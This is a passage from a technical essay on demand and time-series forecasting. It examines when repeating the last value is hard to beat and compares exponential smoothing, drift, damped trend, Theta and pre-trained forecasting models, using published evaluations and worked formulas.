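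| Root mean squared error, one step ahead | Independent | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 28.3 | 6.3 |
| Mean | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Best mix of the two | 20.0 | 6.2 |
| Best mix's relative error | 0.71 | 0.99 |

On the independent series, the last value's error combines this month's noise, which the forecast copies, with next month's, which is unpredictable. Averaging over many months removes nearly all of the copied noise. On the persistent series, averaging would also remove lasting departures from the level.

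A persistent series can drift away from its mean for several periods, which raises the coefficient of variation, while its period-to-period changes stay small. For this reason, Morlidge, in *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast*, prefers the errors of the last-value forecast to the coefficient of variation as a guide to how forecastable a product is.

The coefficient of variation also depends on the length of the record when the level wanders. For a random walk that starts at 100 and moves up or down by about 2 a month, the standard deviation is typically about 4 over two years and 13 over twenty, so the coefficient of variation more than triples. The typical error from using the last value to forecast the next month is 2 in both cases.

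### Noise on a moving level

Most demand series lie between these extremes. Their level moves, and each observation also contains noise that is gone by the next period. The simplest model of such a series has two equations:

yₜ = levelₜ + noiseₜ

levelₜ = levelₜ₋₁ + movementₜ

The noise and the movements are unpredictable and unrelated to each other. A forecaster sees only y. If sales have been running at about 100 and this month's figure is 120, some of the extra 20 may be lasting and some of it noise. Exponential smoothing treats a fixed fraction α of every such surprise as lasting. Its estimate of the level, s, is

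sₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁,

and the forecast for every future period is sₜ. The same rule takes a simpler form if eₜ = yₜ − sₜ₋₁ is the latest forecast error:

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + αeₜ.

The new forecast is 105.4 with α = 0.27, 112.4 with α = 0.62, and 120, the last value, with α = 1.

*Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces the method to Robert Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, who devised it in 1944 to track submarines. Brown later applied it to the demand for spare parts, and the Navy adopted it for its inventory systems during the 1950s because it required storing only one number per part, fewer than a moving average. Gardner credits the economist John Muth with one of the first studies, in 1960, of when such forecasts are optimal.

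For the two-equation model, exponential smoothing is the best linear forecast, and the right α follows from a short calculation. Let P be the variance of the error in the estimated level just before a new observation arrives. The observation brings noise with variance N, so the variance of the one-step forecast error is F = P + N. The weight that leaves the least uncertainty about the level is α = P/F, and the uncertainty that remains is αN. Then the level moves again, which adds the movement's variance, M. In the long run the uncertainty settles at a constant value, so

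P = αN + M.

Substituting P = αF and N = (1 − α)F gives M = α²F. The ratio of movement to noise therefore fixes the smoothing weight:

M/N = α²/(1 − α).

The cost of using the last value instead takes two more lines. The next observation is the forecast plus its error, yₜ₊₁ = sₜ + eₜ₊₁. The current observation is yₜ = sₜ + (1 − α)eₜ, because smoothing accepted only a fraction α of the latest surprise. Subtracting one from the other gives the last value's error:

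yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = eₜ₊₁ − (1 − α)eₜ.

Successive errors of the best forecast are uncorrelated, since otherwise the forecaster could use one to predict the next. The variances therefore add, and the last value's mean squared error is

F × [1 + (1 − α)²].

| Noise variance ÷ movement variance | Best α | Last value's squared error ÷ best | Smoothing's relative error (root mean square) | Correlation of successive changes |
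|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.74 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.53 | 0.81 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.93 | −0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.007 | 0.996 | −0.08 |

Even when the noise around the level is as large as the lasting changes of level, smoothing has a root mean squared error only 7 per cent lower than the last value's. When the lasting changes are much larger than the noise, the gain is too small to detect in any ordinary record.

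The last column provides a simple check. Noise makes a series jump up and fall back, so successive changes tend to have opposite signs. A correlation near −0.5 between successive changes points to noise around a nearly fixed level, and a correlation near 0 points to a random walk. The estimate is unreliable in a short record, and seasonal swings distort it.

The gain from smoothing also shrinks with the horizon, because later movement in the level adds the same amount to the squared error of the last value and of the smoothed forecast. When the noise and the monthly movement in the level have equal variances, the last value's squared error is 15 per cent above the best forecast's at one month and 3 per cent above it at twelve. When the noise variance is ten times as large as the movement's, the excess falls from 53 per cent at one month to 30 per cent at twelve. Economists use the same model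 for inflation, usually letting the two variances change over time.

### The limit at half the squared error

As the movement becomes negligible, α approaches 0 and the factor 1 + (1 − α)² approaches 2. On a flat level with noise, then, no method can have less than half the last value's mean squared error. Paul Goodwin, a forecasting researcher, derived a more general version of this limit in answer to a conjecture of Morlidge's, which Morlidge reports as

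lowest possible ratio = N / [2N + variance of the signal's changes + (mean change of the signal)²].

The signal is everything in the series except the noise. The formula assumes that the forecaster has a perfect method, so that only noise remains in its errors. It also assumes that the noise is independent from period to period, with a mean of zero and the same distribution in every period, and that the change in the signal doesn't depend on the previous period's noise. If the signal is flat, the last two terms are zero and the ratio is 0.5. Its square root is about 0.7, which Morlidge uses as the limit for absolute errors.

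A predictable change in the signal lowers the limit, because a perfect method forecasts the change and repeating the last value misses it. If the noise has a variance of 100 and the signal climbs by 10 every period, the ratio is 100/(200 + 100) = 0.33, or 0.58 after taking the square root. A strong seasonal pattern also lowers the limit, because it increases the variance of the signal's changes.

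If the level wanders at random, its changes enlarge the denominator just as predictable changes do, but no method can predict them, so the perfect method in the first assumption cannot exist. When the variance of these changes is ten times that of the noise, Goodwin's formula gives a ratio of 1/12, or 0.08, but the best achievable ratio, from the smoothing calculation, is 0.99.

The figure of 0.7 for absolute errors also needs a qualification. It is exact for noise with a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and other distributions give other values: 0.75 when all values in a range are equally likely, and less than 0.7 when rare large values dominate. For a flat signal there is nevertheless a limit that holds whatever the noise looks like. For any fixed forecast m,

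|yₜ₊₁ − yₜ| ≤ |yₜ₊₁ − m| + |yₜ − m|,

so the last value's average absolute error can be at most twice that of the fixed forecast. A relative absolute error below 0.5 therefore requires a signal that changes predictably, or luck.

### What companies achieve

Morlidge first tried the limits on two businesses, a maker of fast-moving consumer goods with 124 products over 52 weeks and a maker of consumer durables with 880 products over 28 months. Only 2 per cent of the first company's products and 9 per cent of the second's had a relative absolute error below 0.7. In both, over a quarter of the products had a relative error above 1.

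Morlidge (2014), in *Forecast Quality in the Supply Chain*, then gathered a much larger collection, the source of the finding that half of business forecasts do no better than the last value. Its nine anonymous samples came from eight businesses, some selling to consumers and some to other companies, and covered about 17,500 products with an average of 29 periods each, mostly months. All the businesses used statistical forecasting software, and eight of the nine samples contained forecasts one period ahead.

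Morlidge calculated each product's relative absolute error. It was above 1 for 52 per cent of products overall, 42 per cent in the best sample and 62 per cent in the worst. The median was between 0.94 and 1.06 in every sample. Only 5 per cent of products had an error below 0.5, and only one company had more than a tenth of its products below that level. The average weighted by sales volume was 1.14, or 0.96 without two outlying samples.

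Morlidge found no visible link between a company's relative error and its percentage accuracy, the measure most companies track. Companies with the best and worst percentage accuracy had similar relative errors. This reflects the difference between accuracy and skill.

Some of the failures are due to chance. With 29 forecasts per product, a sensible method applied to a random walk would have a relative error above 1 about half the time. But chance cannot explain why the typical product's relative error was near 1 unless most of the demand was close to a random walk. When demand varies randomly around a flat level, a three-month average has a relative error of about 0.82. A forecast would do as badly as the last value there only if its own errors around that level were as large as the noise. Morlidge could not tell whether the cause was poor choice of method, ill-judged manual changes or unforecastable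 demand, and found similar failure rates in a reanalysis of the M3 forecasting competition.

Manual changes are a plausible reason why companies' forecasts lose to the last value. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in which staff had adjusted a computer's forecast. The adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually improved it. There was only weak evidence that staff were using information the software lacked. These studies compared the adjusted forecasts with the software's forecasts, not with the last value, so they show where errors enter but not how often companies lose to the last value.

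Morlidge points out that a warehouse that keeps a fixed buffer of stock and reorders whatever it sold last period is in effect using the last-value forecast. Lower forecast errors allow a smaller buffer, so a company would need less stock if it stopped forecasting any product whose relative error is above 1.

### Do steady products leave least to gain?

Many practitioners expect the last value to be hardest to beat on steady products. The SAS blog post *A naive forecast is not necessarily bad* quotes Morlidge as saying that when demand is stable, last period's sales are a good predictor and manual intervention almost certainly makes things worse, while messy series offer the most room for good forecasting. The post illustrates this with 5,000 combinations of product and distribution centre at a food manufacturer, where forecast accuracy was high for products with a low coefficient of variation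 and lower for volatile ones.

The formulas support only part of this. On a flat level, the best forecast has the same relative error, 0.71, whether the noise is small or large. But its gain in units and its margin for mistakes are both proportional to the noise. The table assumes that staff adjust the best forecast up or down by about 5 units for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Last value's error | Best forecast's error | Gain in units | Relative error after the adjustments |
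|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 56.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 | 0.71 |

The same useless adjustments nearly double the error relative to the last value on the steadiest product, but barely change it on the noisiest. Practitioners are therefore right that effort helps least and interference harms most on steady products, but wrong to treat this as a limit on forecasting itself, because an unadjusted average would still beat the last value on all four products.

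The other half of the claim, that messy products offer the most room to improve on the last observation, is true only if the variation is noise around a level or a predictable pattern. A random walk with monthly steps of 20 looks as messy as anything in the table, but no other method can be expected to beat its last observation. The coefficient of variation can't distinguish these cases, so a chart of accuracy against it can't either.

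Morlidge's data fit the claim loosely. In one sample of 11,000 products, with monthly forecasts over two years, relative error tended to fall as the coefficient of variation rose, and the steadiest products had relative errors well above 1. Morlidge was unsure why, but suggested bad adjustments or models that treated chance patterns as real. Either would have the same effect as the useless adjustments in the table. Volatile products may also have more promotions and seasonal peaks, which staff can anticipate. But the differences were modest. High-volume products had an average relative error of 0.92 if they were volatile and 1.01 if they were steady, and low-volume volatile products had the highest average, 1.05.

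Morlidge counted all error above a relative error of 0.5 as avoidable, and found that 6 per cent of the products accounted for 64 per cent of it. This helps in deciding which products to look at first. The total avoidable error is probably exaggerated, because relative error can't get below 0.7 for a product with a constant level and bell-shaped noise, and may not get below 1 for a product whose level wanders.

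### Demand with many zeros

At least a third of the sales figures in Morlidge's company samples were zero. Spare parts and slow-moving goods often sell nothing for months and then several units at once, which forecasters call intermittent demand. In *On the categorization of demand patterns*, Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005) proposed sorting such products by the average interval between periods with a sale and the squared coefficient of variation of the quantities sold. They derived the sorting rules by comparing the mean squared errors of three forecasting methods, and tested the rules on 3,000 series from the car industry. The usual cut-offs are now 1.32 periods and 0.49.

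| | Quantities vary little (below 0.49) | Quantities vary a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in most periods (interval below 1.32) | Smooth | Erratic |
| Frequent gaps | Intermittent | Lumpy |

Here the coefficient of variation covers only the periods with a sale. A part that sells in three months out of ten, at about 5 units a time with a standard deviation of 2, has a squared coefficient of 0.16 and counts as intermittent, not lumpy. Over all months, including those with no sales, the squared coefficient is about 2.9. The classification doesn't measure persistence, so it isn't enough by itself to predict whether the last value will be a good forecast. For example, demand for a smooth product may be a flat level with noise or a random walk.

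If sales of this part are independent from month to month, the last value is a poor forecast. After a sale it predicts another sale of the same size, which usually doesn't come, and after a month without sales it predicts no sales. Croston's method, one of the three in the comparison, avoids the problem by smoothing the quantities sold and the intervals between sales separately, then dividing the quantity by the interval. For a part that sells 5 units every 3.3 months, it forecasts about 1.5 units a month.

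Absolute error gives a misleading ranking of such forecasts. If a product sells the same quantity in one month out of ten, at random, a forecast of zero is wrong in 10 months out of 100 on average. The last value is wrong in 18, when a sale follows a month without one or the reverse. The zero forecast therefore has a relative absolute error of 10/18, or 0.56, which is well below the supposed limit of 0.7, yet it is useless for deciding how much stock to hold.

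This is because the median minimises average absolute error, whereas the mean minimises average squared error. When more than half of the periods have no sales, the median is zero, however large the occasional sales are. Morlidge gives an example of five periods, with sales of 5 and 10 units in two of them and none in the rest. Forecasting the correct average, 3, gives a mean absolute error of 3.6, while forecasting zero gives 3.0. The average does better on mean squared error, with 16 compared with 25 for zero.

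But a few large sales can dominate squared error. Morlidge instead proposes adding the absolute value of the average error to the average absolute deviation of the errors from that average. The first term shows whether the forecast is systematically too high or too low. In the example, the measure is 3.6 for a forecast of the average and 3.0 + 3.6 = 6.6 for a forecast of zero.

The choice of measure also affects how recent models appear to perform. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) simulated demand with sales in 30 per cent of periods and an average sale of 5 units. They made 200 series at each of four history lengths, from 24 to 200 periods, and forecast the next 12 periods. One of their methods was TimesFM-3, a pre-trained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026. Its standard forecast is a median. RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE, with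 a square root taken at the end. Because the simulated demand is independent over time, using the last value as the forecast would score about 1 on both measures at any horizon.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Average error (negative = too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| Average of the history | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 | −0.07 to −0.02 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
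| TimesFM-3, mean | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 |

The model's median has a much lower MASE than the average of the history, but always forecasting zero scores lower still. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that a firm following either forecast would keep running out of stock. When they used the mean of the model's predicted distribution, its error was about the same as the plain average's and close to the theoretical limit of 0.71 for independent demand. Four other pre-trained models also made standard forecasts close to zero. The simulation favours the plain average, because real demand for spare parts may drift or cluster in ways that another method could exploit.

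### Ranking 25 methods on a marketplace

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, used real data covering all four demand classes. Their firm runs a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work, and they forecast the monthly spending of each of 1,887 customers. They compared 25 methods, including pre-trained models, from eight starting points over a six-month horizon.

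In a typical month, total spending on the marketplace moved by 7 per cent of its average, while the median customer's spending moved by 32 per cent. Summing the customers cancels much of their separate noise and leaves the movements they share. The firm's own method, a seasonal last value adjusted for recent growth, came second of 19 on the total, and no method was significantly better. On single customers it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. Islam and Mohammed also sorted the customers into increasing numbers of groups and forecast each group's total. The firm's method ranked 5th of 19 with one group, 12th with five and 17th with 625.

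For single customers, most of the better methods' improvement came from simple averaging. The seasonal last value without adjustment had an average RMSSE of 1.100, compared with 0.850 for a weighted average over about three months and 0.831 for TimesFM 2.5, the best pre-trained model. The weighted average achieved about nine tenths of TimesFM's improvement. TimesFM's average RMSSE was 0.76 times that of the seasonal last value, not far above the 0.71 expected for pure noise around a flat level. This comparison is rough because each customer's score has its own scale.

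Changing the measure from RMSSE to MASE, on the same forecasts, moved many methods by several places.

| Method | Rank by RMSSE | Rank by MASE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAR, a neural network trained on all customers | 1 | 4 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| TSB, a method for intermittent demand | 9 | 14 |
| 12-month median | 11 | 8 |
| Croston's method | 13 | 17 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatically chosen | 14 | 18 |
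| Chronos-Bolt, a pre-trained model | 15 | 9 |
| Prophet, a trend-and-season model | 25 | 25 |

Methods that estimate the mean, such as Croston's and exponential smoothing, ranked lower when the measure favored the median, and the 12-month median ranked higher. On this panel, the choice between these two measures mainly affected the middle of the ranking, and the top few and bottom few methods hardly moved. By RMSSE, DeepAR was best for customers with erratic or lumpy demand, another neural network for those with smooth demand, and IMAPA, which combines forecasts made at several levels of time aggregation, for those with intermittent demand.

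The ranking of methods changed more when Islam and Mohammed scored prediction intervals, which give a range for the future value instead of a single number. They built every method's ranges in the same way, from the size of its past errors. The score is the range's width plus a penalty if the actual value falls outside it. Across the 25 methods, the correlation between the interval and single-number rankings was 0.39, and some methods moved by 16 places. The correlation was 0.61 for smooth customers and 0.02 for intermittent ones.

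The ranges were also least reliable where the noise was most irregular. For the firm's own forecasting system, ranges meant to contain 95 per cent of outcomes contained 92 per cent for smooth customers and 74 per cent for lumpy and intermittent ones. Islam and Mohammed repeated the exercise on public sales data from Walmart, and coverage again fell as low as 68 per cent for lumpy products. But the reshuffle did not recur. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with both 7 and 12 methods, and Islam and Mohammed have not found out why the marketplace differs.

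## Trend: when extrapolating a slope beats repeating the last value

Many series tend to rise or fall over time, unlike the noisy series in the previous section, whose level wandered in no particular direction. Economies mostly grow, and the cost of making a new product mostly falls. In such series, the average change is a predictable part of every future change, but the last-value forecast leaves it out. Forecasters who include it must estimate it from past data, and the error in that estimate can make the forecast worse than leaving it out would.

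### The drift threshold

Suppose a series changes by δ per period on average, and an unpredictable shock with standard deviation σ comes on top each time. Over h periods, the total change averages hδ and has variance hσ², so

mean squared error of the last value = hσ² + h²δ².

The drift forecast adds h times the average of the T past changes. That average misses δ by the mean of T past shocks, which has variance σ²/T. Looking h steps ahead multiplies the miss by h, so

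mean squared error of the drift forecast = hσ² + h²σ²/T.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, split the error into the same two parts, accumulated shocks and a misjudged slope, and credit a 1991 paper by Sampson. The shocks add hσ² to the error of both forecasts. The drift forecast is therefore better when σ²/T is smaller than δ², which means

t = √T × |δ|/σ > 1.

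Here t is the drift divided by the standard error of its estimate. The condition does not depend on the horizon h. The difference between the two squared errors is proportional to h², so a longer horizon increases the gain or loss from extrapolating the slope but does not change which forecast has the smaller error.

An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, with shocks of 4 per cent and 40 years of data, has t = 3.2. An exchange rate with a drift of 0.05 per cent a month, shocks of 3 per cent and 240 months of data has t = 0.26. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

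| | Horizon | Last value | Drift | Drift's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1 year | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.91 |
| | 5 years | 13.4 | 9.5 | 0.71 |
| | 10 years | 23.7 | 14.1 | 0.60 |
| Exchange rate | 1 month | 3.00 | 3.01 | 1.002 |
| | 12 months | 10.4 | 10.6 | 1.02 |
| | 60 months | 23.4 | 26.0 | 1.11 |

The exchange rate does drift in this example, but the forecaster still does better to ignore the drift, because the average of 240 monthly changes has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, nearly four times the drift. The drift forecast is as accurate as repeating the last value when T equals (σ/δ)², which is 4 years for the economy and 3,600 months, or 300 years, for the exchange rate.

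Actual exchange rates behave much like the example. *Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013) surveys the research and finds that the random walk with drift typically forecasts worse than the one without. Which version is used as the benchmark can determine whether another method looks good. Among studies of nonlinear exchange-rate models, the one that used the random walk with drift as its benchmark found more support for such models than the two that used the driftless version.

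### Estimating t from the data

A forecaster has only an estimate of t, and chance makes the square of that estimate exceed the square of the true t by about 1 on average. For example, a series with no drift still shows some average change over any finite record, so the square of its estimated t averages about 1. The estimated t should therefore be above √2, or about 1.4, before the drift forecast is the better choice.

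Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, and t varies widely among them. It is about 13 for transistors, 7 for computer memory chips, 1.6 for aluminium and 0.5 for American corn. They dropped the 13 technologies, including corn, whose costs showed no significant fall, which amounted to requiring an estimated t of roughly 1.3.

Among the remaining 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by 2 per cent a year has shocks of about 3.5 per cent, and one whose cost falls by 10 per cent has shocks of about 10 per cent. The drift forecast would then break even with repeating the last value after about three past changes for the slower technology and about one for the faster. Extrapolation suits technology costs unusually well, and Farmer and Lafond had already removed the cases without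 a clear trend.

The threshold assumes independent shocks, but Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that successive cost changes tend to go in the same direction. A run of similar shocks looks like a slope, so this correlation makes the standard error of the estimated slope larger than σ/√T. The drift forecast then needs a longer history to be as accurate as repeating the last value.

### Using part of the slope

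The forecaster can also add only a fraction k of the estimated slope. Per squared step of the horizon, the slope then contributes a mean squared error of

(1 − k)²δ² + k²σ²/T.

The left-hand term comes from leaving out part of the true slope and the right-hand term from the noise in its estimate. Their sum is smallest when

k = t²/(1 + t²).

Repeating the last value corresponds to k = 0 and the drift forecast to k = 1. The two are equally accurate when the best k is one half, which happens at t = 1. The table gives the error that the slope adds, in units of σ²/T. The shocks add further error, which is the same for every k.

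| t | Best share k | No slope (last value) | Half the slope | Whole slope (drift) | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3.2 | 0.91 | 10.00 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Extrapolating half the slope beats both repeating the last value and extrapolating the full slope when t lies between 0.58 and 1.73. Outside that range it is second best, so it is a sensible choice when you have little idea of t.

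The squared estimate of t is too large by about 1, so a rough guide is k = 1 − 1/t², using the estimated t, with k = 0 if the estimate is below 1. This means using 89 per cent of the slope when the estimate is 3, 75 per cent when it is 2, and about 60 per cent for aluminium, where it is 1.6. For corn, the guide gives k = 0, so the forecast is the last value.

### Trends that fade

A fixed share of the slope still extends a straight line for ever. If trends begin and end, today's slope is a good guide to next month and a poor one to next year. The damped trend method deals with this by shrinking the slope further at every step:

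ŷₜ₊ₕ = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope,

where φ lies between 0 and 1, and exponential smoothing supplies the level and the slope. With a level of 100, a slope of 2 and φ = 0.9, the forecast is 101.8 after one step and 112.9 after twelve, and it never passes 118. The undamped line would reach 124 at the twelfth step. Setting φ to 0 removes the slope, and if the smoothing weight α is also 1, the method is the last-value forecast.

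McKenzie and Gardner (2009), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, proposed a model in which the damped trend forecast is optimal. In each period, the current slope continues with probability φ, and otherwise a new, unpredictable one replaces it. The chance that today's slope still holds h periods from now is φʰ, which is its weight in the forecast formula. When φ is 0.9, a trend lasts about ten periods on average.

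Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, compared a smoothing method with and without damping on 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series that Makridakis and colleagues had assembled. They measured the average absolute percentage error.

| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Undamped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 |

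Across all horizons, damping lowered the mean error from 18.1 to 16.2 per cent but the median only from 8.8 to 8.4, so most of the gain came from avoiding a minority of very large overshoots. In a subset of 111 series, the fitted damping parameter φ was below 1 for only about a fifth of the yearly series but for more than 70 per cent of the quarterly and monthly ones, whose trends were more erratic. FORSYS, a commercial system that damped the trend in every series according to its noise, forecast well below the data at long horizons when the trend was strong, so damping every trend was also a mistake. These results don't show that extrapolating a slope beats repeating the last value, because both methods in the table extrapolate a slope.

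In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) fitted the damped trend method to the 3,003 series of the M3 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. The best-fitting version included some slope in about 99 per cent of the series. This is weak evidence of how often a slope would have beaten the last value on new data, because the software chose each version by its errors on the data it was fitting, where extra parameters can hardly hurt. The best-fitting version damped the slope in 84 per cent of the series, or in 70 per cent when the starting slope came from the whole history instead of the first five observations. These damping figures are more informative, since the software would have left φ at 1 if straight lines had fitted better.

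### Theta's half slope

The Theta method, which did particularly well in the M3 competition, makes a similar compromise. It averages a straight line that rises at the fitted slope with a flat smoothing forecast, so the result rises at half the slope. Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed in *Unmasking the Theta method* that this is equivalent to exponential smoothing with a drift added. Hyndman's code for an R forecasting package, *R/theta.R*, sets the drift to half the fitted slope.

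The half comes from the parameter θ, the factor by which the method exaggerates the bends in the series before smoothing, which is normally 2. According to the formula in statsmodels' *The Theta Model*, the documentation of a Python statistics library, the forecast uses a share (θ − 1)/θ of the slope. Setting this equal to the best share, t²/(1 + t²), gives

θ = 1 + t².

The standard θ of 2 is therefore right when t = 1, the very point at which the last value and the drift forecast tie. (For a random walk, the variance of a fitted line's slope is about a fifth larger than that of the average change, which moves the balance slightly.)

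Projecting half the fitted slope is too little when a series has a long, steady trend. The statsmodels documentation fits Theta to US consumer spending from 1980 to 2020. The smoothing weight is 0.9999, so the forecast starts from the last value. The fitted slope is 1.3 per cent a quarter, and Theta projects half of that, 0.65 per cent. Even if the quarterly shocks were as large as 3 per cent, t would be 5.5 and the best share of the slope to project would be about 97 per cent.

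### What trend strength measures

Forecasters often describe a series by its trend strength instead of its t. The calculation starts with a seasonal-trend decomposition, which splits each observation into a smooth trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder. Then

trend strength = 1 − variance of remainder / variance of (trend + remainder),

with negative values set to 0. The result is near 1 if the smooth curve accounts for nearly all of the non-seasonal variation, and near 0 if the remainder does.

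However, the formula does not require the smooth curve to keep going in one direction. If the trend of a driftless random walk is estimated with a 13-month moving average, the walk's departures from that average have a variance of about 1.1σ² whatever the length of the record, where σ is the standard deviation of the monthly shocks. The variance of the whole series is typically about σ²n/8 for n months, so trend strength is about 0.85 for 60 months, 0.96 for 240 and 0.99 for 1,000. By this measure, a long random walk has an almost perfect trend, even though its last value is the best possible forecast.

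Trend strength can also be low when the slope is real. Suppose a series climbs by 0.1 a month for 240 months, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 10. Its trend strength is only about 0.4, yet a line fitted to the series gives a slope about ten times its standard error.

High trend strength is common in practice. Ebrahim and El-Kotory measured it on the last 96 observations of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, a successor to M3, and found a median of 0.87. A driftless random walk of that length scores about 0.9, so trend strength alone can't show whether the typical M4 series has a dependable slope.

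### A test of trend strength as a guide

In *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, Cherif (2026) proposed trend strength as a way to decide when to use a pre-trained forecasting model. Cherif tested this on 36 series from 19 public datasets covering finance, energy, weather, population and industry, with trend strengths from 0.17 to 1.00. Six methods each forecast every series from eight starting points, giving 288 forecasts per method and 1,728 in total.

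Two of the methods were small versions of Chronos, Amazon's pre-trained model. The others were drift, the seasonal last value, Theta, and exponential smoothing with an additive trend and, where possible, a seasonal pattern. The table gives the average MASE for all series and for the halves below and above the median trend strength of 0.816. MASE is scaled by the seasonal last value's error in the history.

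| Method | All series | Low trend strength | High trend strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2.159 | 2.267 | 2.052 |
| Seasonal last value | 1.439 | 1.134 | 1.744 |
| Theta | 1.337 | 1.183 | 1.491 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.656 | 1.671 | 1.641 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.187 | 0.982 | 1.393 |
| Chronos-T5 | 1.256 | 1.052 | 1.459 |

Chronos-Bolt was the most accurate method overall, and its advantage over every other method was significant in pairwise tests, with a corrected p-value of 0.015 against Theta. Cherif also compared average ranks, which must differ by at least 1.257 for the difference to be significant. Chronos-Bolt's average rank was 2.25 and Theta's was 3.14, so their difference isn't significant on that test, although Cherif says it is.

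Cherif's main argument is that classical methods suit strongly trended series and pre-trained models suit the rest. In the low-trend half, Chronos-Bolt won on 78 per cent of the series, and its advantage over exponential smoothing was significant (p = 0.002). In the high-trend half, it won on 44 per cent, and the difference from exponential smoothing was not significant (p = 0.181).

The averages support this rule less than the p-values do. Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average error in the high half too, and with only 18 series in each half, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the methods are equally accurate. In the low half, much of exponential smoothing's poor average came from two datasets, one on a gas furnace (MASE 6.89) and one on electricity demand (5.67). Across the other six datasets with trend strength below 0.816, it averaged 1.11 against 0.95 for Chronos-Bolt,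 a much smaller gap than the 1.67 against 0.98 for the whole low half.

Following the rule literally, with Chronos-Bolt on the low half and exponential smoothing on the high half, would have given an average MASE of 1.31, compared with 1.19 for Chronos-Bolt throughout. Cherif tried a more careful version, which learned a rule from all datasets but one and applied it to the one left out, but it didn't beat always using Chronos either.

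### How much slope each method projects

To find out why Chronos did better, Cherif generated artificial series with a known trend, a fixed seasonal pattern and three levels of noise. Each method forecast 24 steps, and Cherif divided the slope of each forecast by the slope of the series' noise-free continuation. A ratio of 1 means the method extended the trend correctly, and 0 means its forecast was flat.

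| True trend | Theta | Exponential smoothing | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Flattening out | 1.16 | 1.34 | 0.49 |
| Exponential | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt projected too little slope in all three cases, and Cherif describes it as a shrinkage estimator of trend. Shrinking the slope would help on series whose apparent slopes are mostly chance, as the formula for k implies. On series with no trend, Chronos had the lowest error, because exponential smoothing extended slopes that weren't there. But when the trend really is exponential, a share of 0.36 only makes the forecast worse. On the flattening trend, exponential smoothing overshot by a third and Chronos-Bolt undershot by half, while Theta came closest.

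The ratios probably include some seasonal movement as well as trend. Cherif also reports ratios of 0.5 to 0.9 for the series without a trend, where the true slope should be zero and the ratio undefined. Theta's ratio of 0.66 on a linear trend also suggests this, because its formula projects only half the fitted slope.

Shrinking the slope is also unlikely to be the only reason Chronos did well on the real data. Its largest wins included electricity demand, where its MASE was 0.28 against 0.89 for Theta. Such series have strong daily and weekly cycles, and forecasting those cycles more accurately would also produce large wins.

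### The same trend strength, opposite results

Two of Cherif's datasets have a trend strength of 0.994.

| Method | Monthly milk production | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 3.002 | 2.738 |
| Seasonal last value | 0.933 | 2.751 |
| Theta | 0.676 | 2.768 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.458 | 2.764 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.744 | 2.895 |
| Chronos-T5 | 0.715 | 2.852 |

Milk production rose steadily with a regular seasonal pattern, and exponential smoothing had half the error of repeating the seasonal last value. On exchange rates, no method beat drift, the four classical methods had errors within about 1 per cent of one another, and both versions of Chronos did worse, as would be expected if the rates followed a random walk. A rule based on trend strength would not separate the two datasets, even though modelling the trend and season helps only on milk production.

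Cherif did not include the last-value forecast in the exchange-rate comparison. The method that the paper labels naïve is the drift forecast. The results therefore rank the six methods but don't show which of them, if any, would have beaten repeating the last value.

The sample is also small, and several series are channels of the same dataset, so they are not fully independent. Cherif tested only small versions of one family of models and expects larger ones to shrink slopes in the same way, but did not check. The models' ranges were also too narrow. Those meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77 per cent for Chronos-Bolt and 58 per cent for Chronos-T5.

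### When the trend saturates or reverses

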